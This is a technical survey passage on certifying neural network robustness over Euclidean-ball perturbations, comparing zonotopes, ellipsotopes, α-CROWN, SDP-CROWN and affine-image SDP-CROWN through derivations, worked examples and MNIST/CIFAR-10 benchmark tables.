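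Suppose the Euclidean parts of two values are c₁ + a₁ᵀu and c₂ + a₂ᵀu. Their product is a constant, plus terms linear in u, plus the quadratic term (a₁ᵀu)(a₂ᵀu). Over the unit ball, the quadratic term ranges exactly from (a₁ᵀa₂ − ‖a₁‖‖a₂‖)/2 to (a₁ᵀa₂ + ‖a₁‖‖a₂‖)/2. A verifier can therefore keep the linear terms, shift the centre by a₁ᵀa₂/2 and add an error of half-width ‖a₁‖‖a₂‖/2. Doubling the perturbation radius doubles the linear terms but quadruples this error, so products loosen the bounds considerably at larger radii.

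Earlier verifiers for transformers carried linear bounds through the attention layers. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues reported that DeepT certified average radii 28 times as large as the state of the art. A certified radius is the largest at which a verifier can prove robustness, which makes it a lower bound on the true robust radius. Part of the ratio may reflect how loose the earlier bounds were, since it compares two lower bounds without measuring how close either is to the true radius.

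DeepT also certified transformers against attacks that can replace every word in a long text with any of its synonyms. A text of 20 words with three options each has about 3.5 billion versions. DeepT had a high success rate on the texts it tested, and checking every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Depth remains a problem for related methods. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passes zonotope-type sets one layer at a time through a synthetic four-layer transformer with a width of only 32. At a perturbation size of 0.005, the certification rate falls to 12.5% at layer 2 and to zero at layer 3. At a perturbation size of 0.01, it is zero at both layers.

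The same paper recovers certificates in all these cases by replacing the earlier layers with a single linear approximation around the input. The set then has one group of generators and one error term, regardless of depth. However, the method estimates that error from 30 perturbed inputs, and the largest error in this sample can be smaller than the true maximum, so the set may miss some reachable values. Because the error bound is not proved, these results are weaker than DeepT's certificates.

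### Ellipsotopes

Kousik and colleagues developed ellipsotopes, a more general family of sets, in 2021 for robotics and control. An ellipsotope has the form c + Gβ, where G is a matrix of generators and β is a vector of coefficients. The coefficients are divided into groups, and each group must lie in its own unit ball. The coefficients may also have to satisfy linear equations Mβ = m.

An ellipsotope with Euclidean balls and no equations is an ellipsoid if all its coefficients are in one group, and a zonotope if each coefficient has its own group. A multi-norm zonotope has one group for u and a separate group for each entry of v. Ellipsotopes also allow several Euclidean groups, which suits problems with independent sources of Euclidean uncertainty. Two such sets can be added exactly by placing their generators side by side and keeping their groups separate.

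The linear equations also make intersections exact. Intersecting an ellipsotope with a half-space adds one generator and one equation. A verifier could use this to remove the negative outputs that the ReLU step allows. But once the coefficients must satisfy equations, row lengths no longer give the exact ranges, and the verifier must solve a convex optimisation problem for each range.

Such problems take longer to solve when the output set does not intersect the region where a rival class wins, which shows that the network is robust. In tests with up to 20 generators, Kousik and colleagues needed about 0.1 milliseconds to confirm that a set was not empty, but about 10 milliseconds to confirm that a set was empty. For a multi-norm zonotope without equations, the reach formula shows directly whether the intersection is empty.

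Euclidean groups also permit a different kind of reduction. In n dimensions, a group with more than n generators can be replaced by one with n generators and exactly the same ellipsoid, as long as no equations apply. To reduce further, Kousik and colleagues merge two groups into one approximate minimum-volume ellipsoid. If the groups have shape matrices Q₁ and Q₂, the merged matrix is

(1 + ζ)Q₁ + (1 + 1/ζ)Q₂

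for a suitable positive ζ. They found that ζ is usually close to 1, so they use 2Q₁ + 2Q₂ to choose which pair to merge. On random sets in up to 100 dimensions, the volumes from this shortcut correlated strongly with the true minimum volumes and took nearly ten times less time to compute.

A verifier can also move a coefficient out of its Euclidean group and let it vary independently. This always gives a larger set, which the verifier can then reduce like an ordinary zonotope. If it did this to every entry of u, the input ball would become a box and the advantage of the Euclidean part would disappear.

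Kousik and colleagues tested ellipsotopes on a rectangular robot whose position had Gaussian uncertainty. The robot's body has flat sides and the uncertainty region is an ellipse, so neither a zonotope nor an ellipsoid can represent their sum exactly. The table gives the area of the region the robot might occupy along a 12.7-second path, and the time to check that region for collisions.

| Set | Area | Collision check |
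|---|---|---|
| Ellipsotope | 111 m² | 1.73 s |
| Zonotope | 153 m² | 1.08 s |
| Ellipsoid | 178 m² | 1.37 s |

The ellipsotope's area is 27% smaller than the zonotope's, but its collision check takes 60% longer. A second test involved detecting a fault in a two-dimensional system by checking whether a measurement fell outside the predicted set. With ellipsoidal noise, ellipsotopes detected the fault in 26.6 time steps on average. Constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose coefficients must satisfy linear equations, took 59 steps when 8 or 14 generators approximated the noise, and failed to detect the fault with three. Ellipsoids alone also failed to detect it.

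Each step took 4.2 milliseconds with ellipsotopes and 28.8 with the constrained zonotopes that found the fault. Much of that difference comes from the software, since the ellipsotope code was 4.5 times as fast even when both programs represented identical sets. These systems also have only two or three state variables. In a network layer with thousands of neurons, solving a convex problem for every range would take far more computation than computing the row lengths that DeepT needs. Chiu and colleagues (2026) instead use the linear image of the previous layer's set as a constraint within backward bound propagation.

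## SDP-CROWN: balls and axis-aligned ellipsoids in bound propagation

The affine-image method extends SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues published in 2025. For each layer, SDP-CROWN stores only the centre and radius of a ball or, in an extension, the centre and semiaxes of an axis-aligned ellipsoid. It uses the ball or ellipsoid only to choose better linear bounds for a backward pass that otherwise follows α-CROWN.

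### How α-CROWN bounds a ReLU

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, describe the backward pass behind α-CROWN. It needs an interval for every preactivation. If the interval does not cross zero, ReLU is linear on it and the verifier uses that line exactly. If a neuron ranges from −p to q, with p and q both positive, the verifier needs one line below ReLU and one above it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (qz + pq)/(p + q).

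The upper line passes through ReLU's values at both ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose the backward pass reaches this layer with the expression cᵀReLU(z), where c holds the coefficients of the layer's ReLU outputs. If cᵢ is positive, the pass uses the lower line, which contributes a slope of αcᵢ and no offset. If cᵢ is negative, it uses the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one. The upper line contributes a slope of cᵢq/(p + q) and an offset of cᵢpq/(p + q). For a neuron that ranges from −1 to 3 and has coefficient −1, both the slope and the offset are −¾.

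Summing over all the neurons gives a lower bound gᵀz + h, which the verifier carries back to the input by substituting z = Wx + b at each linear layer.

Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve α by gradient steps and stop at any time. Xu and colleagues point out that, for fixed intervals, the best α gives the same bound as a linear program built from them. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than such a program because it can also tune the slopes it uses to compute the intervals.

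The method performs very well on other problems. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN with case splitting, won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition from 2021 to 2025. The method's poor results on Euclidean balls therefore need an explanation specific to those balls.

### What a box costs

The verifier minimises the final linear function exactly over the input ball, so this step adds no looseness to the linear part of the bound. The intervals affect the bound only through the lines they determine. Doubling both endpoints of every interval leaves the slopes unchanged and doubles the offsets. A loose enclosure therefore weakens the bound mainly through the offsets.

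Together, the intervals describe a box. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The lines have to be valid at these corners, even though no perturbation in the ball can reach them. Chiu and colleagues (2025) conclude that the box can effectively increase the attack radius by a factor of √n.

An example with 784 values in a ball of radius 1 around zero shows how much of this reaches the final bound. The function is minus the sum of the values' ReLU outputs, and its true minimum is −28, reached when every value equals 1/28. Each value ranges from −1 to 1, so each neuron contributes a slope of −½ and an offset of −½.

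| Method | Smallest value of the linear part | Offset | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box for both parts | −392 | −392 | −784 |
| α-CROWN: ball for the linear part, box for the offset | −14 | −392 | −406 |
| SDP-CROWN: ball for both parts | −14 | −14 | −28 |

Bounding the linear part over the ball removes half of the excess, and the other half comes from the offset. SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's slopes but computes an offset that only has to be valid on the ball.

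### An offset for the ball

Suppose a layer's preactivations lie in a ball of radius r around ẑ. For given slopes g, the best valid offset is

h = min cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖₂ ≤ r.

This problem is not convex. Theorem 4.1 of the 2025 paper gives a lower bound on its minimum, and the proof starts by splitting each preactivation into a positive and a negative part. Write zᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are nonnegative and at least one of them is zero. Then ReLU(zᵢ) = uᵢ, and the objective becomes linear:

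Σ (cᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ + gᵢvᵢ.

Since uᵢvᵢ = 0, the square of zᵢ is uᵢ² + vᵢ². The ball constraint becomes

Σ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) − 2ẑᵀ(u − v) ≤ r² − ‖ẑ‖².

The only remaining nonconvex constraint is uᵢvᵢ = 0. Chiu and colleagues relax it by replacing uᵢ² and vᵢ² with new variables Uᵢ and Vᵢ and requiring the matrix with rows (1, uᵢ, vᵢ), (uᵢ, Uᵢ, 0) and (vᵢ, 0, Vᵢ) to be positive semidefinite. The zeros stand for the product uᵢvᵢ. This semidefinite relaxation uses three-row matrices instead of a large one connecting all the neurons, because the ball constraint adds up squares of single neurons and contains no product of two different neurons.

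The relaxed condition allows a neuron to be active with some weight w and inactive with weight 1 − w, whereas w is 0 or 1 for a real neuron. The weights must satisfy Uᵢ ≥ uᵢ²/w and Vᵢ ≥ vᵢ²/(1 − w).

The last step takes the dual, which replaces the ball constraint with a penalty of strength λ. The verifier subtracts the right-hand side of the constraint from the left, multiplies the result by λ/2 and adds it to the objective. This term is zero or negative everywhere in the ball, so the minimum of the new objective is still a valid lower bound. The new objective also separates into one small problem per neuron. An active neuron contributes (λ/2)uᵢ² + aᵢuᵢ and an inactive one (λ/2)vᵢ² + bᵢvᵢ, where

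aᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ and bᵢ = gᵢ + λẑᵢ.

If aᵢ is negative, the first expression has its minimum at uᵢ = −aᵢ/λ and equals −aᵢ²/(2λ) there. Otherwise its minimum is 0. The same holds for the second expression with bᵢ. A mixture of the two states cannot go lower than the better of them, so neuron i contributes −φᵢ²/(2λ), where φᵢ = min{aᵢ, bᵢ, 0}. Adding these contributions to the constant from the ball constraint gives the theorem:

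cᵀReLU(z) ≥ gᵀz − ½(λ(r² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ) for every z in the ball.

The bound holds for every positive λ and any slopes g, so a verifier can tune λ and α together by gradient steps and stop early without losing soundness. The theorem adds one parameter per layer, whereas an ordinary semidefinite verifier optimises about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons, and its running time grows roughly as n³.

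SDP-CROWN obtains its balls by ball-to-ball propagation, as LipNaive does, although a verifier could also use smaller radii from a method like LipSDP. The paper's printed formula for the centres multiplies the weight matrices together and leaves out ReLU, so taken literally it can give an invalid ball. For example, in a network with one neuron per layer and all weights equal to 1, the second preactivation at the input −1 is ReLU(−1) = 0, but the formula puts the centre at −1, and a ball of radius 0.5 around −1 does not contain 0. A sound centre is the layer's value at the unperturbed input.

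### Balls centred at zero

If ẑ = 0, the vector φ no longer depends on λ, and the best choice, λ = ‖φ‖₂/r, gives an offset of −r‖φ‖₂. With α-CROWN's slopes, the entries of φ are cᵢ/2 for negative coefficients and 0 for the rest. α-CROWN's own offset over the box around the ball is −r‖φ‖₁, so Theorem 5.2 of the 2025 paper replaces the ℓ₁ norm of φ with its ℓ₂ norm.

The sum is at most √n times the length, with equality when all n entries are equal. If only k entries are nonzero and these are equal, the gain is √k, so a layer with a single negative coefficient gains nothing. Chiu and colleagues prove that the gain is "at most" √n, but they mistakenly write "at least" later in the paper. They also prove that the new offset is exact for a ball centred at zero, whatever the slopes.

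### The three-layer example

The miniature network from the first section is an example for each step. Its second layer has preactivations z₁ and z₂, and its output is −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). α-CROWN, using intervals from a forward pass with boxes, gives a lower bound of −2 on the output.

SDP-CROWN starts with the same slopes, g = (−½, −½). Ball-to-ball propagation puts the second layer's preactivations in a disc of radius 2 around zero. Both entries of φ are −½, so ‖φ‖² = ½ and the offset is −½(4λ + 1/(2λ)). The best λ is √(1/8) ≈ 0.35, which gives an offset of −√2.

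Passing the slopes back through the second layer gives coefficients of zero, because the two terms cancel. At the first layer, the ball has radius 1 and centre (1, 1), and the formula reduces to −λ/2. Letting λ go to 0 is best and adds nothing to the offset. The final bound is −√2, the exact minimum, even though the second layer's true image is only a line segment inside the disc.

However, this example overstates the ball's advantage because Chiu and colleagues compute α-CROWN's intervals with boxes for simplicity, which gives −2 to 2 for each neuron. Tracing z₁ back to the input instead gives z₁ = x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −√2 to √2 over the disc. Each upper line would then have an offset of √2/2, and α-CROWN would also reach −√2.

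The reason is that the factor √n compares a ball with the box around that ball, while α-CROWN can use the smaller box around the layer's true image. Suppose a layer maps an input ball of radius ρ to an ellipsoid centred at zero. Neuron i then has a half-width of ρ times the length of row i of W. Combining this with the offsets above shows that the ball improves on the tightest box by at most

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁,

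where the σᵢ are the layer's singular values. This ratio is √n only if there are n equal singular values, in which case the image is itself a ball. The second layer in the example has singular values 2 and 0, so the ratio is 1 and the ball cannot do better than the tightest box. For the 2 × 2 matrix worked by hand earlier, the limit is 1.07.

For the first layer of ConvLarge, √n is about 181, but the layer has only 3,072 inputs, which limits the gain to about 55. When a layer stretches its inputs unevenly, the ball can also give a worse offset than the tightest box. SDP-CROWN's theoretical advantage therefore depends on layers that stretch their inputs fairly evenly, which are also the layers where a ball fits well.

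### Balls with other centres

The preactivations of a real network are rarely centred on zero, and Chiu and colleagues state that they cannot derive the gain analytically when the centre is nonzero. In small examples, the gain can be much smaller than √n and is sometimes negative.

For 100 neurons in a ball of radius 2 centred at (1, …, 1), each with coefficient −1, every neuron ranges from −1 to 3, so α-CROWN gives each a slope of −¾ and an offset of −¾, for a total offset of −75. Theorem 4.1 gives −30 with the same slopes, which is smaller by a factor of 2.5, compared with √n = 10. At the centre of the ball, each ReLU contributes −1 and each line −¾, so the total offset cannot be above −25 for any set that contains the centre unless the slopes change.

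The bound itself still improves. If the linear part ranges over this ball, its minimum is −90, so SDP-CROWN improves α-CROWN's bound from −165 to −120, which is exact.

With only one such neuron, the ball and the interval contain the same points, from −1 to 3. α-CROWN's offset of −0.75 is exact, while the best offset from Theorem 4.1 is −0.875. Theorem 4.1 is looser here because the active and inactive states give the same minimum at the best λ, ¼, which allows the relaxation to mix them. With two neurons in the ball, Theorem 4.1 gives −1.25, which is tighter than α-CROWN's −1.5. Both offsets are valid, so a verifier could compute both and keep the better one.

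### Axis-aligned ellipsoids

The 2025 paper also extends the method from balls to axis-aligned ellipsoids, which can give each neuron a different range.

Suppose the layer's input lies in an axis-aligned ellipsoid with centre x̂ and semiaxes d, so that every point has the form x̂ + diag(d)s with ‖s‖₂ ≤ 1. Here diag(d) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of d. The verifier first computes y, the vector of row lengths of W diag(d), and then

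κ = ‖diag(y)⁻¹W diag(d)‖₂.

The new ellipsoid has centre Wx̂ + b and semiaxes κy. Subtracting the centre from any output leaves W diag(d)s. Dividing coordinate i of this vector by κyᵢ gives a vector of length at most (1/κ)·κ·‖s‖₂ ≤ 1, so the new ellipsoid contains every output. The argument works for any positive vector y, and using the row lengths is a heuristic.

As with balls, ReLU moves the centre and leaves the semiaxes unchanged. This would not hold for a tilted ellipsoid, because shrinking a single coordinate can move a point outside it. The semiaxes depend only on the weights and ρ, so the verifier can compute them once per network and reuse them for every image, as it does with spectral norms.

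Theorem 4.1 extends to axis-aligned ellipsoids by rescaling. Dividing each preactivation by its semiaxis turns the ellipsoid into a unit ball, and ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so the extension still needs only one λ per layer.

However, the new ellipsoid overestimates each neuron's range by a factor of κ, since neuron i has a true half-width of yᵢ over the input ellipsoid and the new ellipsoid gives it κyᵢ. The factor κ is 1 only if the rows of W diag(d) are perpendicular. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, κ is at least the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. In the first layer of ConvLarge, the ranges are therefore at least √(32,768/3,072) ≈ 3.27 times their true width.

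### Intersecting the ellipsoid with the box

The box has exact ranges for this first layer but includes corners that no input reaches. The ellipsoid removes corners, but its ranges are too wide. Theorem C.1 of the 2025 paper gives an offset that only has to be valid on their intersection. In the 2 × 2 example, the ellipse cuts off all four corners of the box, and the number of corners doubles with each added dimension.

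The proof adds one constraint per neuron, that ReLU(zᵢ) lies on or below α-CROWN's upper line. For a neuron that ranges from −pᵢ to qᵢ, this is equivalent to the interval itself, because ReLU rises above the line on both sides of the interval. Repeating the derivation with a multiplier τᵢ ≥ 0 for each of these constraints gives the offset

−½(λ(1 − Σ ẑᵢ²/dᵢ²) + 2Σ τᵢpᵢqᵢ + ‖φ‖²/λ),

where ẑ and d are now the centre and semiaxes of the ellipsoid around the preactivations, and

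φᵢ = dᵢ·min{cᵢ − gᵢ + τᵢpᵢ − λẑᵢ/dᵢ², gᵢ + τᵢqᵢ + λẑᵢ/dᵢ², 0}.

Setting every τᵢ to zero gives the offset for the ellipsoid alone. Letting λ approach 0 and setting τᵢ = −cᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ) for neurons with negative coefficients and 0 for the rest gives exactly α-CROWN's offset. With the best multipliers, Theorem C.1 is therefore never worse than α-CROWN for the same slopes and intervals, which Theorem 4.1 cannot guarantee. In the example with one neuron between −1 and 3, Theorem C.1 recovers the exact offset of −0.75.

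This guarantee requires one parameter per neuron in addition to the λ for each layer. Evaluating the formula still takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

### The 2025 benchmarks

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on the nine networks they had retrained to have small spectral norms, using the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 for each network. These experiments used balls. SDP-CROWN and α-CROWN each took 300 gradient steps.

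Chiu and colleagues also ran three stronger methods related to α-CROWN, limiting the search to 300 seconds. β-CROWN splits an undecided neuron into active and inactive cases, bounds each case and repeats. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude some points no input can produce. The solver that finds these inequalities was given the actual Euclidean ball rather than the box around it. The table lists the best result of the three for each network, and the times are averages per image.

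| Network | ρ | α-CROWN | Best of the three relatives | SDP-CROWN | PGD upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1 | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% (173 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 0% (17 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 81.5% (12 s) | 84.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0% (66 s) | 0% (304 s) | 79.5% (88 s) | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 20% (201 s) | 49% (12 s) | 55.5% |
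| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (193 s) | 49.5% (16 s) | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 36% (101 s) | 42.5% (10 s) | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 6% (4.4 s) | 18% (220 s) | 43.5% (9 s) | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 22.5% (9.2 s) | 31.5% (133 s) | 46% (25 s) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (282 s) | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

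On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN proves 127 of the 200 images robust, compared with 5 for α-CROWN and 12 for BICCOS. On eight of the nine networks, it comes within 10 percentage points of the PGD upper bound. It beats LipNaive, which uses the same balls, on every network, by 2.5 to 16.5 points.

On most of these networks, SDP-CROWN takes noticeably longer than α-CROWN, up to about three times as long on CNN-A, although the paper describes the overhead of the extra parameter as negligible. SDP-CROWN is still much faster than the methods that split cases.

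Tighter intervals alone would not close the gap between α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN. LP-All, an older verifier, solves a linear program for every preactivation to get the tightest intervals this kind of relaxation allows, and it uses the exact input ball as a constraint. It verified 9% of the images on the MNIST MLP, 10% on MNIST ConvSmall and 24.5% on CNN-C, and was too slow for the other networks. On ConvSmall, it took 0.6 hours per image and verified 143 fewer images than SDP-CROWN. α-CROWN's main weakness on these networks is therefore that it relaxes each neuron separately, and tuning its lines further would help little.

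A second experiment measured the offsets directly on three of the networks, averaged over 90 margins and a range of radii. SDP-CROWN's average offset was consistently tighter than α-CROWN's. On the convolutional networks, α-CROWN's offset fell steeply as the radius grew, while SDP-CROWN's did not. This agrees with the theory that the box loosens the bounds through the offsets.

### The exception

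On the MNIST MLP, all three case-splitting methods verified more images than SDP-CROWN. GCP-CROWN verified 41%, compared with SDP-CROWN's 32.5%, but took about 70 times as long. This network has only 200 hidden neurons, so a search can settle whether many of those neurons are active or inactive within the time limit. The same search makes little progress on networks with thousands of hidden neurons.

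BM-Full, a full semidefinite verifier, did better than both on this network. It verified 53% of the images, close to the PGD upper bound of 54%, but took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks. It verified 20.5 percentage points more than SDP-CROWN, which suggests that using a ball at each layer loses a lot of information even when the spectral norms are small. However, BM-Full also uses LP-All's tighter intervals, which may explain part of the difference.

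The 53% may also be too high. In the 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues report a PGD upper bound of 50.5% for this network at the same radius. If both papers used the same network and images, PGD found adversarial examples for at least five of the 106 images that BM-Full certified. Chiu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### What the choice of networks leaves open

Chiu and colleagues say they retrained the networks to make the comparison meaningful, since every verifier scores near zero on a network with no robustness. But the training penalised the spectral norms that determine the size of SDP-CROWN's balls, so even in the last layers a ball is at most a few times as wide as the input ball. α-CROWN does not use these norms, so it benefits less directly from the penalty. The benchmark therefore favours SDP-CROWN and does not measure its performance on networks trained in the usual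 way, where the balls grow far larger.

The 2025 paper also gives no verified accuracy for the ellipsoid extension or for Theorem C.1. Both should matter most for networks that stretch some directions much more than others, but the retraining discourages such uneven stretching. In the 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues report results with Theorem C.1 on five networks trained without the penalty. On these networks, SDP-CROWN's verified accuracy falls much further below the PGD upper bound.

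## Affine-image SDP-CROWN: keeping the rotated ellipsoid

On the five networks trained without a norm penalty, SDP-CROWN proves between 9% and 42% of the test images robust, while the PGD upper bounds range from 53% to 98.5%. Chiu and colleagues (2026) attribute the shortfall to SDP-CROWN's axis-aligned ellipsoids, which can be far too wide, and to its linear bounds, which reuse slopes that α-CROWN computed for a box. Their new verifier, affine-image SDP-CROWN, adds the exact linear image of the previous layer's set as a constraint and optimises the slopes freely.

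### Where the axis-aligned ellipsoid is too wide

As in the 2 × 2 layer worked by hand, SDP-CROWN's axis-aligned ellipsoid is too wide by the condition number of the rescaled weight matrix in the image's narrowest direction. If the semiaxes are d before the layer and d_z after it, this matrix is

diag(d_z)⁻¹ W diag(d).

Its condition number was 1.618 in that example but can be arbitrarily large. It is 10 for two neurons with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and it grows as their weights become more alike.

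SDP-CROWN's rule for the semiaxes adds to the problem because it multiplies all of them by the same factor κ. Suppose 91 inputs lie in a unit ball around zero. Ten neurons copy the first input, and 90 others each copy a different one of the remaining inputs. The ten copies raise κ to √10, so all 100 semiaxes become 3.16, although no neuron's value exceeds 1. If the function to bound is minus the sum of the 100 ReLU outputs, with a slope of −½ for each neuron, the best offset is −6.9 over the true image, −15.8 over SDP-CROWN's ellipsoid and −50 over the box. Intersecting the ellipsoid with the box still gives −15.8.

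The paper lists the norm product of every network it tests but no condition numbers, so the evidence that bad conditioning causes the shortfall is indirect. It comes from how much the new constraint helps.

### Slopes chosen for another set

α-CROWN can tune only the slopes of neurons with positive coefficients. Chiu and colleagues show that this causes no functional loss over a box, since the best α gives the exact minimum there. SDP-CROWN keeps the same slopes but applies them to a different set. They remain good enough for an ellipsoid centred at zero, but not in general for other centres.

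The previous section's example shows the effect. It had 100 neurons, each with coefficient −1, in a ball of radius 2 centred at (1, …, 1). The intervals from −1 to 3 fix every slope at −¾, and SDP-CROWN's offset is −30. If the layer's weights keep the sum of the 100 preactivations at 100 for every input, the linear part is always −75 and the bound is −105. With slopes of −1, the linear part is −100 and the same theorem gives an offset of −1, so the bound is −101. The true minimum is −100.99.

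The slopes of −¾ gave the exact minimum over the ball alone. They do worse here because the linear part's variation cancels when it passes back through the weights, while the offset remains. A verifier can account for this by optimising the slopes through the whole backward pass. In the 2025 paper, Chiu and colleagues had already mentioned free slopes as a possible extension.

### Three constraints on the same preactivations

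Affine-image SDP-CROWN requires its linear bound to hold only at preactivations that satisfy three conditions:

- z lies in the box of interval bounds;
- z lies in SDP-CROWN's axis-aligned ellipsoid, with centre ẑ and semiaxes d_z;
- z = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid, which has centre x̂ and semiaxes d.

At the first layer, the third condition describes the reachable set exactly. At later layers, W is still exact, and the only geometric loss comes from the ellipsoid the layer receives. Multi-norm zonotopes also keep the linear image, but they need a generator matrix that grows at every ReLU. Here the verifier stores only centres and semiaxes, because the network already contains W.

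### From a dense constraint to a sum over rows

The verifier now needs an offset that is valid on this set. Theorem 4.1 of the 2025 paper used one multiplier λ for a whole layer. The new bound gives each neuron its own multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0 and needs a number σ such that

Σ λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² ≤ σ for every z in the image.

Each point of the image has the form ẑ + W diag(d)u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1. Substituting this turns the requirement into

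σI ⪰ diag(d)Wᵀ diag(λ)W diag(d),

where ⪰ means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalue. The smallest valid σ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix on the right.

The inequality with σ describes an axis-aligned ellipsoid with semiaxes √(σ/λⱼ), so choosing the multipliers amounts to choosing this ellipsoid. The matrix condition checks that it contains the tilted image. SDP-CROWN fixes one ellipsoid per layer in advance, while the new method can choose a different one for each quantity it bounds. In the example with ten copied neurons, it can give the copies semiaxes of √10 and the other 90 neurons semiaxes of 1, which yields the exact offset of −6.9.

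The matrix is difficult to work with because it has a row for every input of the layer. For the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, it is 3,072 × 3,072, or 9.4 million entries. It also changes whenever a gradient step changes λ. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, faced a similar constraint in a verifier for whole networks and found that projecting onto it directly was difficult and required a lot of computation. They rewrote the problem in terms of eigenvalues and used only products of the matrix with vectors, so they did not need to store the matrix.

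Chiu and colleagues instead look for a simpler condition that implies the matrix condition, though the resulting σ may be larger than necessary. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) includes network verification in its discussion of methods with this kind of trade-off.

The 2026 paper describes the original SDP-CROWN as using the condition

σ ≥ ‖W diag(d)‖₂² · max λⱼ.

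It needs only a spectral norm, which the verifier can compute once. It is exact when all the multipliers are equal. Otherwise, it uses the largest multiplier for every neuron, so lowering the others does not reduce σ.

The replacement uses diagonal dominance. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) explains in its background on matrix certificates that a matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Gershgorin's circle theorem implies that a symmetric diagonally dominant matrix has no negative eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix is scaled diagonally dominant if multiplying it on both sides by some positive diagonal matrix makes it diagonally dominant, and it also has no negative eigenvalues.

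For a symmetric matrix M and positive scales l, define

γᵢ(M, l) = max{0, Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|}, where the sum runs over j ≠ i.

Setting σ to the largest γᵢ satisfies the matrix condition for any positive scales. The verifier can therefore tune the scales by gradient steps along with its other parameters, without running an iterative eigenvalue calculation.

### The three conditions on the 2 × 2 layer

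Take the matrix W with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), the unit disc as input, and multipliers λ = (1, 0.1). Then

Wᵀ diag(λ)W has rows (0.475, 0.175) and (0.175, 0.275).

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 0.577. Without scaling, the row sums are 0.475 + 0.175 = 0.65 and 0.275 + 0.175 = 0.45, so the Gershgorin condition gives 0.65. With l₂/l₁ = 0.58, both row sums are 0.577, which matches the largest eigenvalue.

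| Condition | σ | Semiaxes of the resulting ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Exact eigenvalue | 0.577 | 0.76 and 2.40 |
| Spectral norm | 2.618 | 1.62 and 5.12 |
| Gershgorin, unscaled | 0.65 | 0.81 and 2.55 |
| Gershgorin, best scaling | 0.577 | 0.76 and 2.40 |

The spectral condition gives an ellipse more than twice as wide as necessary in both directions. For a set centred at zero, the best offset is proportional to √σ, so with these relative multipliers the offset would also be more than twice as large.

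Scaling always closes the gap for two inputs, but it may not for three or more. The Gershgorin condition uses absolute values, and the best scaling gives the largest eigenvalue of M after all its off-diagonal entries have been made positive. That equals the true eigenvalue if flipping the signs of some inputs would make those entries positive anyway. With mixed signs this can be impossible. The matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) is an example. With all multipliers equal to 1,

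WᵀW has rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 2).

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 3, but every row sum is 4, and no scaling lowers the largest row sum. The spectral condition gives exactly 3 because the multipliers are equal. The Gershgorin condition can therefore be looser than the spectral condition it replaces.

The gap can be much larger in a dense layer. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs, independent random weights and equal multipliers, the Gershgorin condition gives a σ about 6.5 times too large, because it adds the absolute values of the 999 small off-diagonal entries in each row, which would mostly cancel if added with their signs.

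Convolutional layers suit the method better. Each convolutional neuron takes input from only a small window of the image, and the entry of Wᵀ diag(λ)W for two inputs can be nonzero only if some window contains both. With windows of 4 × 4 pixels, an input can share a window only with positions in the 7 × 7 neighbourhood around it. Each row of the matrix therefore has at most 49 nonzero entries out of 784 for an MNIST image, and 147 out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has three colour channels. The sums are shorter, and the GPU code computes only the nonzero entries.

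### Theorem 1

The main theorem combines all three constraints. Let sⱼzⱼ + tⱼ be α-CROWN's upper line for neuron j. For any slopes g, any multipliers λⱼ > 0, τⱼ ≥ 0 and η ≥ 0, and any positive scales l,

cᵀReLU(z) ≥ gᵀz + h

at every z that satisfies the three conditions, where

h = −Σ τⱼtⱼ − ½[η + max γᵢ(M, l) + Σ (φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²)],

M = diag(d)Wᵀ(diag(λ) − η diag(d_z)⁻²)W diag(d), and

φⱼ = min{cⱼ − gⱼ + τⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − λⱼẑⱼ, gⱼ + τⱼsⱼ + λⱼẑⱼ, 0}.

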